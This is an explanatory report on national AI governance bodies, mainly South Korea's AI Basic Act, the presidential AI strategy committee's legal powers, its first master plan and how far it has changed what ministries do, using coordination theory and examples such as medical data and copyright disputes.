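# National AI governance bodies: central committees, AI safety institutes and three-year master plans

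## What are these bodies, and what would show that they have real authority?

National AI governance bodies are the offices and plans through which a government tries to steer artificial intelligence (AI) policy across all its ministries. Three forms are common: a central committee that coordinates the ministries, an AI safety institute that tests AI systems and studies their risks, and a government-wide plan that officials renew every few years. South Korea has written all three into one law, the AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026.

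The president chairs South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the master plan and enforces most of the AI Basic Act. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), the country's safety institute opened in November 2024, before parliament had voted on the law, and the committee started in its present form in September 2025. In February 2026 the committee completed the first master plan, which covers 2026 to 2028 and contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. Each recommendation gives a named ministry one thing to do, usually by a deadline.

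Koreans often call such a committee a "control tower", which in government usage means a central body whose job is to steer and coordinate the ministries on one subject. Asia Business Daily's *Implementation of the AI Basic Act... Government Launches Full-Scale Industry Support* used the phrase when the law came into force. Pilots have to obey an airport's control tower, but a Korean committee with that name may or may not have the power to give a ministry an order. The name therefore doesn't show whether the committee changes what ministries or AI companies would otherwise have decided.

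### One question, several ministries

Suppose a Korean company wants to train a model to read chest scans, using images and notes that a hospital already holds. The Medical Service Act, which falls under the health ministry, strictly limits outsiders' access to patient records and typically requires the patient's consent. If the hospital first pseudonymises the records, replacing names and other identifiers so that nobody can readily tell who the patient is, the Personal Information Protection Act applies instead, and a separate regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, oversees it. If the project involves research on human subjects, the Bioethics and Safety Act also requires a review board's approval and written consent. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025), a legal guide, divides the rules this way. In a 2021 journal article, *Privacy Protection and Data Utilization*,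 Shin put the number of regulations touching medical data at more than 19 and complained that they left the term "medical data" unclear.

The science ministry also has a stake because it runs the national system for supplying training data. 김 (2026) reports in *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과* that the cabinet approved the ministry's rules in October 2026 for opening up more of the training data that government projects produce.

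The offices talk to each other. The privacy commission and the health ministry held a joint roundtable on the rules for medical data in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Moves to Rationalize Health and Medical Regulations*. Digital Today's *PIPC holds on-site meeting to rationalise rules* reports that hospital researchers and medical AI developers brought the commission practical problems, namely how to judge whether they had pseudonymised data well enough and what they could do with the data of patients who had died.

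A central committee exists to settle disputes that ministries can't resolve by talking. If one ministry wants tighter limits on access to hospital scans and another wants more training data, the committee has to decide which rule gives way. Rewriting the hospital rules, building a secure data store and paying for a trial could occupy three ministries for years. A periodic plan puts those jobs in order and sets out who must finish each one and by when.

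An AI safety institute supplies missing technical knowledge. Once the company has trained its model, somebody has to test what the model does, for instance whether a user can get it to repeat a patient's record, and legal drafting can't answer that. This example is at the edge of most institutes' work, because they focus mainly on the most advanced general-purpose models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes of that time as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Their central activity was evaluation, which meant running a system through many tasks to learn what it can do in areas such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

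### Why ministries find it hard to coordinate

After the attacks of September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security announced that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico. It did not tell the State Department, which issues passports and suddenly had to produce millions of them. *The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters, 2018) uses the episode to show how one office's decision can create work for another. Several of the causes Peters gives for such failures apply directly to line ministries, which have their own field, budget and legal powers. They guard their budgets and staff, and they hoard information because it gives them power. Their managers answer for their own targets and get little credit for helping another ministry. Officials' professional training also shapes how they see a problem. Health officials and police see illegal drug use differently,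 and health and industry officials would probably differ in much the same way over hospital records.

Peters also warns against treating every failure to coordinate as a defect. Governments create specialised ministries because expertise is valuable, and combining all the state's data on its citizens can threaten their privacy. A privacy regulator that refuses to hand over patient records may be doing its job. So even if a central body has the power to overrule a ministry, it may not always be right to use it.

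The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave the standard account of how ministries coordinate. In *negative coordination*, one ministry drafts a proposal and the others check only whether it would harm them. Any that would be harmed object, and the proposal is changed or dropped. In *positive coordination*, the ministries look together for a better option than any would have drafted alone, and settle at the same time who bears the burden. Scharpf and Renate Mayntz found that negative coordination was the normal practice in the German federal bureaucracy in the 1970s. The cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries still disagreed, so officials designed their proposals to avoid objections.

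Negative coordination is cheap, and it protects everyone from harm. Its weakness is that little gets through. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, put a number on this. Let one actor propose something it likes, and let the interests of all the others be unrelated to the proposer's and to one another's. Each of the others then has an even chance of finding the proposal acceptable. With $n$ actors the probability that nobody objects is

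$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

which is one half for two actors, one in eight for four, and one in 512 for ten. Real ministries do not have random interests, and they serve the same government, so the figures are an illustration and nothing more. The direction is what matters: every extra seat at the table with a veto shrinks the room for new ideas. Pure negative coordination has a further drawback where circumstances change quickly. If an existing rule goes stale, it stays in place for as long as any veto-holder is better off with it.

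Positive coordination, a joint search for the best solution, requires ministries to be open about what they want and what they could accept, which makes them easy to exploit when they bargain over costs. It also takes far more time. In Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulation, a mixed approach produced relatively large gains for moderate effort. A small coalition worked out a joint solution among its members, then cleared it with everyone else and compensated those who stood to lose. For an AI committee, this result favours a small core of ministries over a joint search that includes them all, and suggests that the core needs the means to compensate the others.

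Creating a joint body does not by itself lead ministries to practise positive coordination. Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert (2016), in *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?*, studied three working groups in the German federal government through documents and 24 interviews. Only the immigration group showed positive coordination, and its subgroups had barely begun to meet. In the groups on climate adaptation and raw materials, one ministry led and the others protected their own areas of responsibility. One member of the climate group said, "Everyone has to represent the perspective of one's home ministry."

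### Metcalfe's scale

Scharpf's two terms cover two ways of reaching agreement. Les Metcalfe, a scholar of public management, developed a finer, nine-step measure by comparing the twelve countries then in the European Community. He published it in the OECD's *Regulatory Co-operation for an Interdependent World* (1994). The right-hand column below applies the nine steps to the hospital scans.

| Step | What happens between organisations | The hospital scans |
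|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each decides alone, within a clear division of responsibilities | The health ministry and the privacy commission write separate rules |
| 2 | They inform each other | Each sends the other its drafts |
| 3 | They consult | Each comments, and the drafter may ignore the comments |
| 4 | They avoid open disagreement | Both give hospitals the same answer, whatever they think in private |
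| 5 | They search for agreement | They write one joint guideline |
| 6 | A third party arbitrates | A central body rules on a dispute over consent |
| 7 | The centre sets limits | No ministry may add a further approval stage, or spend above a ceiling |
| 8 | The centre sets common priorities | Medical AI comes ahead of other data projects, and ministries plan accordingly |
| 9 | One strategy governs everything | Ministries merely carry it out; Metcalfe includes this step only for completeness |

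Each step on the scale depends on the ones below it, so an attempt to set common priorities (step 8) will fail if nobody is sure who is responsible for what, or if ministries keep challenging the arbitrator's rulings. Metcalfe thought politicians were especially likely to assume that the lower steps were already in place. A government that sets up a committee and has it publish national priorities may be attempting a step near the top of the scale without several of the lower ones.

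The most important change in authority comes between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, everything depends on consent and any ministry can still withdraw, but from step 6 onwards someone other than the ministry can settle the matter.

### To advise, to deliberate, to resolve, to bind

Statutes mark that break with a handful of verbs, and they are easy to run together.

A body that *advises* gives an opinion, which the minister can ignore. If a body *deliberates*, a matter must go to it for discussion before anyone decides, though the discussion need not change the outcome. A body that *resolves* votes and adopts a decision in its own name. Korean law often combines deliberating and resolving, and a committee with the power to "deliberate and resolve" votes on a matter rather than only advising on it. A decision *binds* when it changes what somebody else must do or may lawfully do, and a vote has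 that effect only if the statute attaches a consequence to it.

A recent change to Korean privacy law has the missing piece. Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, explains the amendment: organisations may use lawfully collected personal data in its original form to develop AI, without the consent of the people concerned, if the privacy commission approves the particular case by resolution. Four conditions guide the commission:

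- anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough for the purpose
- safeguards are in place
- the purpose includes a public interest, a social benefit or the protection of individuals
- the risk of unfair infringement is markedly low

Parliament passed the amendment on 20 August 2026 (이, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과*). It takes effect on 9 March 2027. The draft decree of 23 November 2026 sets out how the commission would deliberate and decide on applications, and would require users to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*).

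Here the resolution is the permission. A company that loses the vote cannot rely on the exception, and a company that wins it may do what it otherwise could not. Compare an imaginary resolution that "ministries should promote the sharing of medical data". The same verb appears in both, and the second leaves every ministry exactly where it was. (Min's own worry runs the other way: with so much resting on the regulator's judgement, who supervises the regulator?)

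### Five tests of decision authority

Decision authority is the power to settle a question so that a ministry or a company must act differently. Five tests help show whether a body has it.

1. Legal force. Does a law oblige anyone to follow the body's decisions, and what happens to those who do not? A duty to "respect" or "take into account" a decision, with no consequence attached, is a weak pass at best.
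2. Control of money. Can the body grant, withhold or move funds? Peters counts the budget among the main tools that the centre of a government has for making ministries pursue common priorities. Money also buys off objections, which is what the successful coalitions in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation needed.
3. Staff of its own. Officials on loan from a ministry will usually go back to it, and the members of the German climate group saw speaking for their home ministries as their main task. A body without its own analysts also has to rely on what the ministries choose to tell it.
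4. A recorded case of prevailing over an objecting ministry or company. The record has to show the objection, the decision and a change in what the objector then did.
5. Survival of a change of leader. A president's personal envoy can get a great deal done on the president's authority. If ministries stop listening once that president leaves or loses interest, the authority was on loan.

A body can have legal force, money and staff and never use them, so the tests should not be added up into a score. A clear pass on the fourth test counts for most, because it is the only test of authority in use. A fail on it is weaker evidence, because a ministry that expects to lose may drop its objection before anyone writes it down, and even a strong committee could then leave a thin record. This explanation needs some support from the other tests, since a ministry has little reason to give in early to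 a body with no legal force and no money.

The tests need to be adjusted slightly for safety institutes and master plans. For a safety institute, the objector will often be a company, and the change to look for is the company delaying, altering or withholding a model. A plan has no staff, so the third test applies to whichever office checks that ministries carry out the plan.

In an invented example, a country sets up a Medical Data Council under its prime minister. By law, no ministry may issue a new rule on health data until the council has voted in favour. The council has no budget, and seventeen of its twenty officials are on one-year loans from ministries. In its first year, it votes that hospitals should open their scans to approved developers. The health ministry objects and, after the vote, publishes a guideline restating the old consent rule. An election then brings in a new prime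 minister, who hands the role of chair to the health minister.

The council only partly passes the first test. The law gives it a veto, the instrument of negative coordination, so it can stop a new rule but cannot make anyone write one. It fails on money and barely passes on staff. On the fourth test, there is a recorded case, which the council lost. On the fifth, the statute survived the election, but the council's independence from the health ministry did not. The council would pass the second test if hospitals received their equipment grants only after it had certified that they were sharing scans. The health ministry's guideline would then matter much less.

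None of the verdicts would change if this council had met eleven times and published four reports in its first year. Steps 2 and 3 of Metcalfe's scale produce meetings and documents, but every ministry keeps its full independence at those steps. A large number of meetings or reports can even be a bad sign if the same dispute keeps coming back. The German climate group produced a plan that the cabinet approved, but the plan contained no joint projects, and each project stayed under a single ministry.

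The same doubt applies to the number of tasks in a plan, since ministries can list work they were going to do anyway. Araujo and colleagues had this problem in 2024 with the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of research organisations whose website listed many projects. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to those projects or whether its members would have done them anyway.

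## What does South Korea's law let its presidential committee decide?

The AI Basic Act lets the National AI Strategy Committee vote on government-wide AI policy, including the master plan, and recommend that a ministry change a law or a system. The ministry must then draw up a plan for making the change, but the Act does not penalize it for writing a weak plan or failing to carry out a good one.

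The rules are in Articles 6 to 10. In the current version, which the government promulgated on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311, they cover:

- Article 6: how the science minister makes the master plan
- Article 7: the committee and its members
- Article 8: what the committee votes on and what it can recommend
- Article 9: when a member must stay out of a decision
- Article 10: the expert committees underneath it

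In its official English contents list, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) translates the committee's name as "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy", so the committee has two English names.

### Who drafts, who votes and who carries out

Under Article 6, the science minister drafts a master plan every three years, after asking the other ministries and local governments for their opinions and requesting any documents the plan requires. The committee then deliberates and votes on the plan, and each ministry carries out the parts in its own field. Minor changes don't need a vote, according to the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), which summarises the Act as it stood before the 2026 amendment.

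Article 8 lists many other matters for the committee to vote on, including research and investment strategies, data centres, international norms, policy on AI systems that could seriously affect people's lives or rights, and regulations that hold the AI industry back. The last item is anything else the chair considers necessary. Since the chair is the president, the president can bring almost any question about AI to the committee.

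Whoever writes a proposal has an advantage over the people who vote on it. On 20 February 2025 the committee, then in an earlier form, held its third meeting and considered a paper on computing infrastructure from Yoo Sang-im, the science minister at the time. The paper, the National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), contains a one-sentence resolution adopting the minister's proposals as attached. Yoo submitted the paper on the day of the vote. Members may well have seen earlier drafts, but the text they voted on at the meeting was already finished.

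The law makes the science minister responsible for drafting the master plan, but the committee's own members can do much of the work. For the first plan, the committee's eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups met about 100 times in three months and had a draft ready in November 2025, according to the plan itself, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Its cover names both the committee and the science ministry. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published in September 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, also described the plan as led by the committee.

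### Fifty members, most of them civilians

The committee began in 2024 as the National AI Committee under President Yoon Suk-yeol. It grew out of a high-level AI strategy council that the science ministry had launched that April, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. In the 2025 presidential campaign, Lee Jae-myung promised to strengthen the committee and to lead AI governance in person. His government replaced it by decree on 4 September 2025, three months after he won. The next day, the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim explained how the new committee differed from the old one in *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025).

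| | 2024 committee | Committee under the September 2025 decree |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 45 | Up to 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One, a civilian | Three, including a civilian who works full-time |
| Ministers and agency heads | Ten, including those for finance, science, industry and privacy | Adds the ministers for defence, health, environment, labour and small business |
| Matters for decision | Major AI policies, research and investment, infrastructure, regulation | Adds national vision and long-term strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on implementation and results |
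| Council of chief AI officers | None | Created |

The extra seats matter in the hospital case. For its first year, the committee could vote on regulation affecting medical AI while the health minister had no seat, although the head of the privacy commission had one. A health minister on the committee can object before the vote, and will find it harder to claim afterwards that the committee never understood how hospitals work.

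Coordination and checking are the more ambitious additions. The 2024 committee could adopt a policy on data centres, say, but its remit did not expressly include settling a quarrel between two ministries over who should run them. The new one has that job, and it also has to check whether ministries do what they agreed to do. (The Act already let the committee analyse how ministries carried out the master plan. The decree extended the checks to AI policies and projects in general.)

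Because the president has other duties, the full-time vice-chair does most of this work between meetings. The first vice-chair, Im Moon-young, left to run for the National Assembly, and the post was vacant until late August 2026, according to Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026). Im's successor, Ha Jeong-woo, had been the president's first senior secretary for AI. On taking office, Ha promised that the committee would "actively resolve inter-ministerial disputes", as Money Today's *Newly appointed Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee* (2026) reports.

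Most of the committee's members come from outside government. Shin & Kim describe the civilian majority as a way to allow "industry-driven AI policies", which suggests that members' ties to industry are partly intended. If decisions need only a simple majority, the civilians could outvote all the ministers together. The risk is that they vote for whatever suits their employers.

Article 9 handles members' conflicts of interest through exclusion, challenge and recusal. In Korean procedure, exclusion removes a member from a case automatically, a challenge is someone else's request that the member step aside, and recusal is the member's own choice to do so. These rules work well when it is obvious who would benefit from a decision. If the committee were choosing a company to supply the state with AI chips, for example, a member who worked for one of the bidders would plainly have to step aside.

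Recusal is harder to apply to strategy. The first master plan recommends that the science ministry work out how the country can adopt more Korean-made AI chips, which would help every Korean chip designer. If every member with a stake in that question recused themselves, the committee would lose many of the people who understand chips.

Ha's career raises the same difficulty. Ha is a former executive of Naver, South Korea's largest search company, and a well-known advocate of "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI models. Naver builds such models, and the master plan includes public support for building them. Money Today alleges no conflict of interest, and a person can believe in sovereign AI without wanting to enrich a former employer. Making the vice-chair's post full-time also helps, since it is harder to combine with a job in industry. Other civilian members can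 keep their jobs while advising the government, so avoiding conflicts of interest among them depends heavily on how strictly the committee applies Article 9.

### What the 2026 amendment moved into statute

The committee of September 2025 rested on a presidential decree, which a president can replace without asking parliament. Lee's Decree No. 35735 repealed the rules behind Yoon's committee and ended the terms of all its appointed members, including the civilians, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. Earlier resolutions stayed valid, and the support team's work, budget and seconded officials carried over to the new committee.

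Its reliance on seconded officials counts against the committee on the test of having its own staff.

On 30 December 2025 parliament amended the Act to include the new committee. The amendment merged nine bills by agreement between the parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the amendment gave the committee its present name and widened its membership and mandate. Digital Today adds that the amendment strengthened the committee's power to deliberate and resolve, and wrote its role as control tower into law. These changes took effect on 22 January 2026 with the rest of the Act. Some unrelated parts of the amendment, such as those on public purchasing of AI, did not have detailed rules until 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*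 (2026).

The amendment also prevented a conflict between the Act and the existing decree. The Act as parliament first passed it in 2024 allowed for 45 members and one vice-chair, a smaller committee than the one already at work. Because a statute outranks a decree, the smaller size would have applied once the Act came into force.

A future president would now need parliament's help to abolish the committee. Much of its structure is easier to change because it is set by the Act's enforcement decree. Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026 that the decree covers the committee's detailed composition and operation, and provides for the subcommittees, special committees, support team and council of chief AI officers. A president could shrink these bodies by issuing a new decree, or could ignore them.

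### The council of chief AI officers

Each ministry with a seat on the committee has a chief AI officer, normally its vice-minister. Local governments have equivalents at deputy-mayor level. Together they form a council that prepares AI measures and advances projects. The president picks the council's chair from the committee's members. In practice the president's senior secretary for AI chairs it, according to the National AI Strategy Committee, and the council discussed the draft master plan before the committee adopted it.

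Vice-ministers are a sensible choice because they run their ministries from day to day. They can say whether a task is feasible and assign people to do it, whereas a junior official would have to go back and ask. But a vice-minister still works for a minister, and nothing in the council's design changes that. Radtke and colleagues found that members of German working groups spoke mainly for their home ministries, and Korean vice-ministers have at least as much reason to do so. The chair has direct access to the president and could use it to persuade a reluctant vice-minister to cooperate, but that access gives the chair no legal power to overrule one.

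Other officials also work in the officers' field. According to the master plan, rules on public and private data are scattered over several laws, and four separate committees supervise data policy or settle disputes about it. Public bodies also have one officer for opening data to outsiders and another for using data in administration. The government named a national chief data officer only in February 2026, and the plan noted that month that the country still had no chief technology officer. The committee gave itself until mid-2026 to work out how the three roles should fit together.

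The hospital dispute over chest scans, for example, is mostly about data, so the health ministry's chief AI officer may agree to something that is for another official or a different committee to decide.

### A recommendation to the health ministry

The first master plan includes a real recommendation similar to the hospital case. The health ministry was to work out, by the second quarter of 2026, how to obtain medical data from several institutions for training AI and how to combine it with public data, and to include a plan for legislation. According to the background note, most Korean hospitals and clinics are private, which makes it hard to join their records to the state's.

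Suppose the company that wants to train a model on chest scans complains to the committee, and some members propose a bolder recommendation, that the health ministry change its rules by the end of 2027. Any approved developer could then use pseudonymised scans from any hospital willing to share them.

The proposal would start in a subcommittee. By ITIF's count, there were eight in September 2025, covering subjects such as data, society and defence, but none was devoted to health. The data subcommittee seems most likely to handle the proposal, and its members would probably care more about the supply of data than a health official would. The health ministry would object that a patient with a rare disease could be recognisable even without a name. This stage can take a while, and the ministry has good reason not to hurry it.

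Next, the proposal goes to the council of chief AI officers, where the health vice-minister asks for a small edit so that the ministry would "review" its rules rather than "change" them. The other members may well agree, since they have their own recommendations to worry about. With this edit, the ministry gives up very little and leaves no record of refusing anything.

If the original verb survives, the full committee votes on the proposal with the health minister present. Under the negative coordination that Scharpf described, the minister's objection would probably be enough to stop the proposal. A vote removes that veto, at least formally, and the minister is outvoted. But if the president dislikes open disagreement, the proposal may never reach the agenda, which would leave the minister with a veto in practice.

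After the vote, the recommendation goes to the ministry, which Article 8 now requires to draw up a plan for the improvement. The ministry's lawyers could first dispute whether this duty applies. According to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, the Act as first passed lets the committee make recommendations on the proper use of AI, AI ethics, and the safety and reliability of the technology. Giving developers more scans to train on doesn't fit any of these well. The committee could reply that its list of matters for a vote includes regulations that hold back the industry. It would probably win the argument because the president chairs it, but the ministry's reading is plausible.

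If the ministry accepts the duty, it still decides what goes into the plan. The duty as ITIF describes it has no deadline and no minimum content. The ministry could schedule a study for 2027, public hearings for 2028 and a decision for later. It could propose a new guideline for hospitals and leave the consent rules unchanged. It could also write the plan the committee wanted and then put other work first.

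The health ministry may also lack the power to do some of what the committee wants. It can draft a bill to amend the Medical Service Act and decide how strongly to defend it, but only parliament can pass it. The ministry's plan doesn't bind the privacy commission either.

By 2028 the committee has checked on progress and found that nothing has changed. It can publish this finding, summon the vice-minister to explain, or adopt the recommendation again in stronger words, but it can't rewrite the ministry's rules itself.

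The committee also cannot fine anyone. The Act gives enforcement powers to the science minister, who "may order the artificial intelligence business operator" to stop or correct a violation (Article 40, official translation, quoted in *The Law of Stop*, 2026). According to DLA Piper, violations that can lead to such an order include failing to label AI-generated content, failing to manage the risks of the most powerful models, and neglecting the safety duties for high-impact systems. An operator that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won.

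The law's definition of an AI business includes state bodies that develop AI or offer services with it. In principle, the health ministry could therefore receive an order if it ran a diagnostic system and broke the safety rules, but ignoring the committee is not grounds for an order.

The committee has even less direct power over AI companies. It can send them recommendations about safety and ethics, but the duty to draw up a plan applies to state bodies, and companies can disregard the recommendations. Only the science minister or another regulator can give a company a binding order.

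South Korea's president appoints ministers and can dismiss them. The president also chairs the committee, so a health minister who defies it is defying the president. This is probably the strongest pressure on the ministry at any stage, and it doesn't come from the AI Basic Act.

### Is the committee a "de facto master regulator"?

The think tank ITIF likes most of the committee's design but thinks the committee has too much power over regulation. It wants a single body to set the national vision and direct funding towards it, so that the government doesn't scatter its resources over unconnected projects. But it objects to Article 8, which in its view lets the committee dictate regulatory changes to ministries and so makes the committee a "de facto master regulator".

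ITIF argues that a committee responsible for AI across many sectors will know only a little about each, even with expert subcommittees. The health ministry understands the risks of medical AI, the financial regulator understands algorithmic trading, and the transport ministry is best placed to deal with self-driving cars. ITIF predicts that the committee's rules would be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. It therefore asks parliament to amend Articles 7 to 9 so that the committee keeps the master plan and the allocation of resources but can no longer dictate regulatory changes.

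The law's wording doesn't support the strong form of this claim. Article 8 lets the committee recommend or express an opinion. According to ITIF's own summary, the ministry must then establish a plan to implement the improvements. The ministry writes that plan with its own specialists, so health officials would draft a new rule on medical AI, for example. That is close to the division of labour ITIF asks for. ITIF proposes an amendment to remove the committee's power to dictate, but the law doesn't grant that power. The amendment would mainly free ministries from having to answer the committee's recommendations.

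Parliament has strengthened the committee since ITIF wrote, but there is little sign that this has made the criticism more accurate. DLA Piper still describes the committee's role under the amended Act as "high-level policy deliberation and coordination", and expects existing regulators to keep handling issues in their own fields, such as the privacy commission on privacy and the Fair Trade Commission on competition.

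ITIF's phrase "de facto" suggests a better argument, that a recommendation from a committee under the president may work like an order, whatever the statute calls it. A health minister who wants to keep the job could adopt a bad rule because the committee asked for it, and the lack of a formal sanction wouldn't protect patients. This risk is real, but the president could put the same pressure on the minister without a committee, and ITIF's amendment wouldn't prevent that. Article 8 does add a formal occasion for the pressure, and it may let the president attribute the decision to experts.

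The wording gives more support to the opposite worry, that the duty is too weak, because a ministry can satisfy Article 8 with a document. If the AI committee votes that hospital rules should change, they stay the same until the health ministry or parliament changes them, whereas the privacy commission's vote on training data takes effect by itself.

Its new job of coordinating ministries has the same gap, because the Act attaches no consequence to ignoring the committee's rulings. If the committee rules on a dispute between the health ministry and the science ministry, it looks like the third-party arbitrator in the sixth step of Metcalfe's scale, except that an arbitrator's ruling has to settle the matter. Ministries may well follow the committee's rulings while the president backs it. Without that backing, they are probably back at the fifth step, seeking an agreement that either can refuse.

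The committee therefore narrowly passes the test of legal force. A duty to draw up a plan is stronger than a duty to "respect" an opinion, because a ministry that produces no plan breaks the law. The ministry must also put its intentions in writing, so the committee, parliament and journalists can compare them with what it later does. But a health ministry determined to keep its consent rules could fully comply with Article 8 and still keep them.

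## Has the Korean committee changed what ministries do?

The committee has changed some of what Korean ministries do, mostly by getting them to agree. Neither its own lists of achievements nor press reports of its meetings describe a case in which it overruled a ministry. The record is short, though. The committee started work in September 2025 and had no full-time head for almost four months of 2026.

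### Two committees that didn't outlast their presidents

President Moon Jae-in created the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution by decree in 2017. The "fourth industrial revolution" was a popular name at the time for the spread of AI, big data and connected machines. The committee's job under the decree was to discuss and coordinate policy, while the ministries kept control of budgets and regulations. The committee closed in 2022, the year Yoon Suk-yeol succeeded Moon, and Yoon set up a different committee to work on digital government.

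Yoon's National AI Committee of 2024 appeared stronger because the president chaired it and it could vote on policy, but it had little time to use that vote. Parliament impeached Yoon in December 2024, which suspended his powers. He was still suspended when the committee voted in February 2025 to expand the country's AI computing capacity, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025.

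The policy outlasted the committee. On 15 April 2025, eleven days after the court's ruling, the ministries published a joint follow-up paper, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025), and asked parliament for about 1.8 trillion won in extra AI spending. They planned to spend 1.46 trillion won on 10,000 advanced AI chips that year, and they set a timetable for a national AI computing centre. Lee Jae-myung's government kept the plan for the centre, and the science ministry had begun construction by August 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*.

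This probably reflects the science ministry's influence more than the committee's. The science minister wrote the proposal and the ministry ran the project. The National AI Committee's February paper attributed the hurry to the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which a ministry responsible for AI would have noticed without the committee. The vote may still have made it easier to get the money.

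In September 2025, Shin & Kim expected Lee's committee to go beyond giving advice and become a strategic body with real influence.

| Date | What the full committee took up |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Launch; the direction of the master plan |
| 25 February 2026 | The master plan; a redesign of government information systems; a roadmap for reporting security flaws |
| 6 November 2026 | A framework for AI legislation; seven task forces; data sharing between public bodies |

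### A fire and an order from the president

Eighteen days after the committee's launch, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a state data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries away from the computers. All 709 government systems in the centre stopped, and restoring them fully took 95 days. On 28 September, soon after the fire was put out, the president told the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems and report back, according to the committee's paper on the redesign, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

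The centre belongs to the interior ministry, which could have expected to write the reform itself. Instead, the committee set up a task force and wrote it, so in this case it did take over work from a ministry. By May 2026 the government planned to build 134 disaster recovery systems within the year and to test backups on private cloud services for three important systems, including the one that handles the state's finances. Digital Today lists these plans among the committee's results.

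It's hard to tell how much of this the committee caused. After a fire that stopped 709 systems, any interior ministry would have built backups. The committee may have made the reform broader or faster, but it could intervene only because the president had ordered it to.

The security roadmap has a similar origin. Companies and public bodies reported 2,383 security breaches in 2025, up from 1,887 the year before, including large ones at the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and the retailer Coupang. In December the president told the cabinet that the country needed a new kind of digital security system. The committee responded with a scheme in which outside researchers look for flaws and report them to the owner, and the flaws are then fixed and disclosed. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026) contrasts this scheme with Korea's older habit of one-off inspections.

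Both items suggest that the committee is useful to a president who wants a plan from somebody other than the ministry in charge. This gives the committee some influence, but that influence comes from the president.

### Three hundred meetings

On 29 May 2026 the committee reported that since its launch it had held about 300 subcommittee meetings, four meetings of the council of chief AI officers and two plenary meetings. It had also received 559 opinions from the public on the draft master plan. It had ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force.

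If the meetings were split evenly, each subcommittee met about four times every five weeks. That is a lot for people who mostly have other jobs, so the committee is unlikely to exist only for show. The meetings also give ministries regular contact with people who build AI systems.

As with the invented Medical Data Council, we can't tell from a count of meetings whether any ministry changed its mind. The low counts for the senior bodies are more informative. The council of vice-ministers, who can make commitments for their ministries, met only about once every two months. The full committee, which casts the formal votes, met twice in almost nine months. A steering committee had met 18 times by then and probably made more of the practical decisions.

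One result on the May list did change officials' daily work. Korean civil servants have long exchanged documents as hwp files, the format of a Korean word processor, which AI software has trouble reading. The committee agreed with the interior and culture ministries to restrict hwp attachments on government systems such as the official e-mail service, and to encourage open formats instead. There is no sign that either ministry objected. The change is small but useful, because the government can't do much with AI if AI can't read its files. Ministries might leave a problem like this alone for years, because no single ministry suffers enough from it to act.

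### The copyright dispute

The committee's work on copyright comes closest to a dispute between ministries. AI developers often train their models on text, music and pictures that belong to other people, and in Korea they couldn't be sure when the law allowed it. Baek Eun-ok, a computer scientist who heads the committee's data subcommittee, said that some developers had given up on using such data. Instead of requiring permission first, Baek wanted a system of "use first, settle later", in which a company could train on works whose owners were hard to find or had not opted out, and pay afterwards.

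In the draft master plan of 15 December 2025, the committee recommended that the culture ministry prepare a change in the law by the second quarter of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training* describes the change as a revision of the Copyright Act. *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance* (Park, 2026) says it would be an amendment to the AI Basic Act or a separate "AI Special Act". JoongAng called the proposal "technically a recommendation" but said it would probably go ahead unchanged once a plenary chaired by the president had adopted the plan.

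In January sixteen organisations representing creators, including writers, musicians, choreographers and broadcasters, angrily rejected the recommendation in a joint statement. They feared that companies would use their work and in practice never pay. They also thought the opt-out was worthless to most of them, because it relied on technical markings that an individual novelist or composer is unlikely to know how to add. The Korean music copyright association argued that a creator who is paid after the fact has less bargaining power than one who can refuse to sell.

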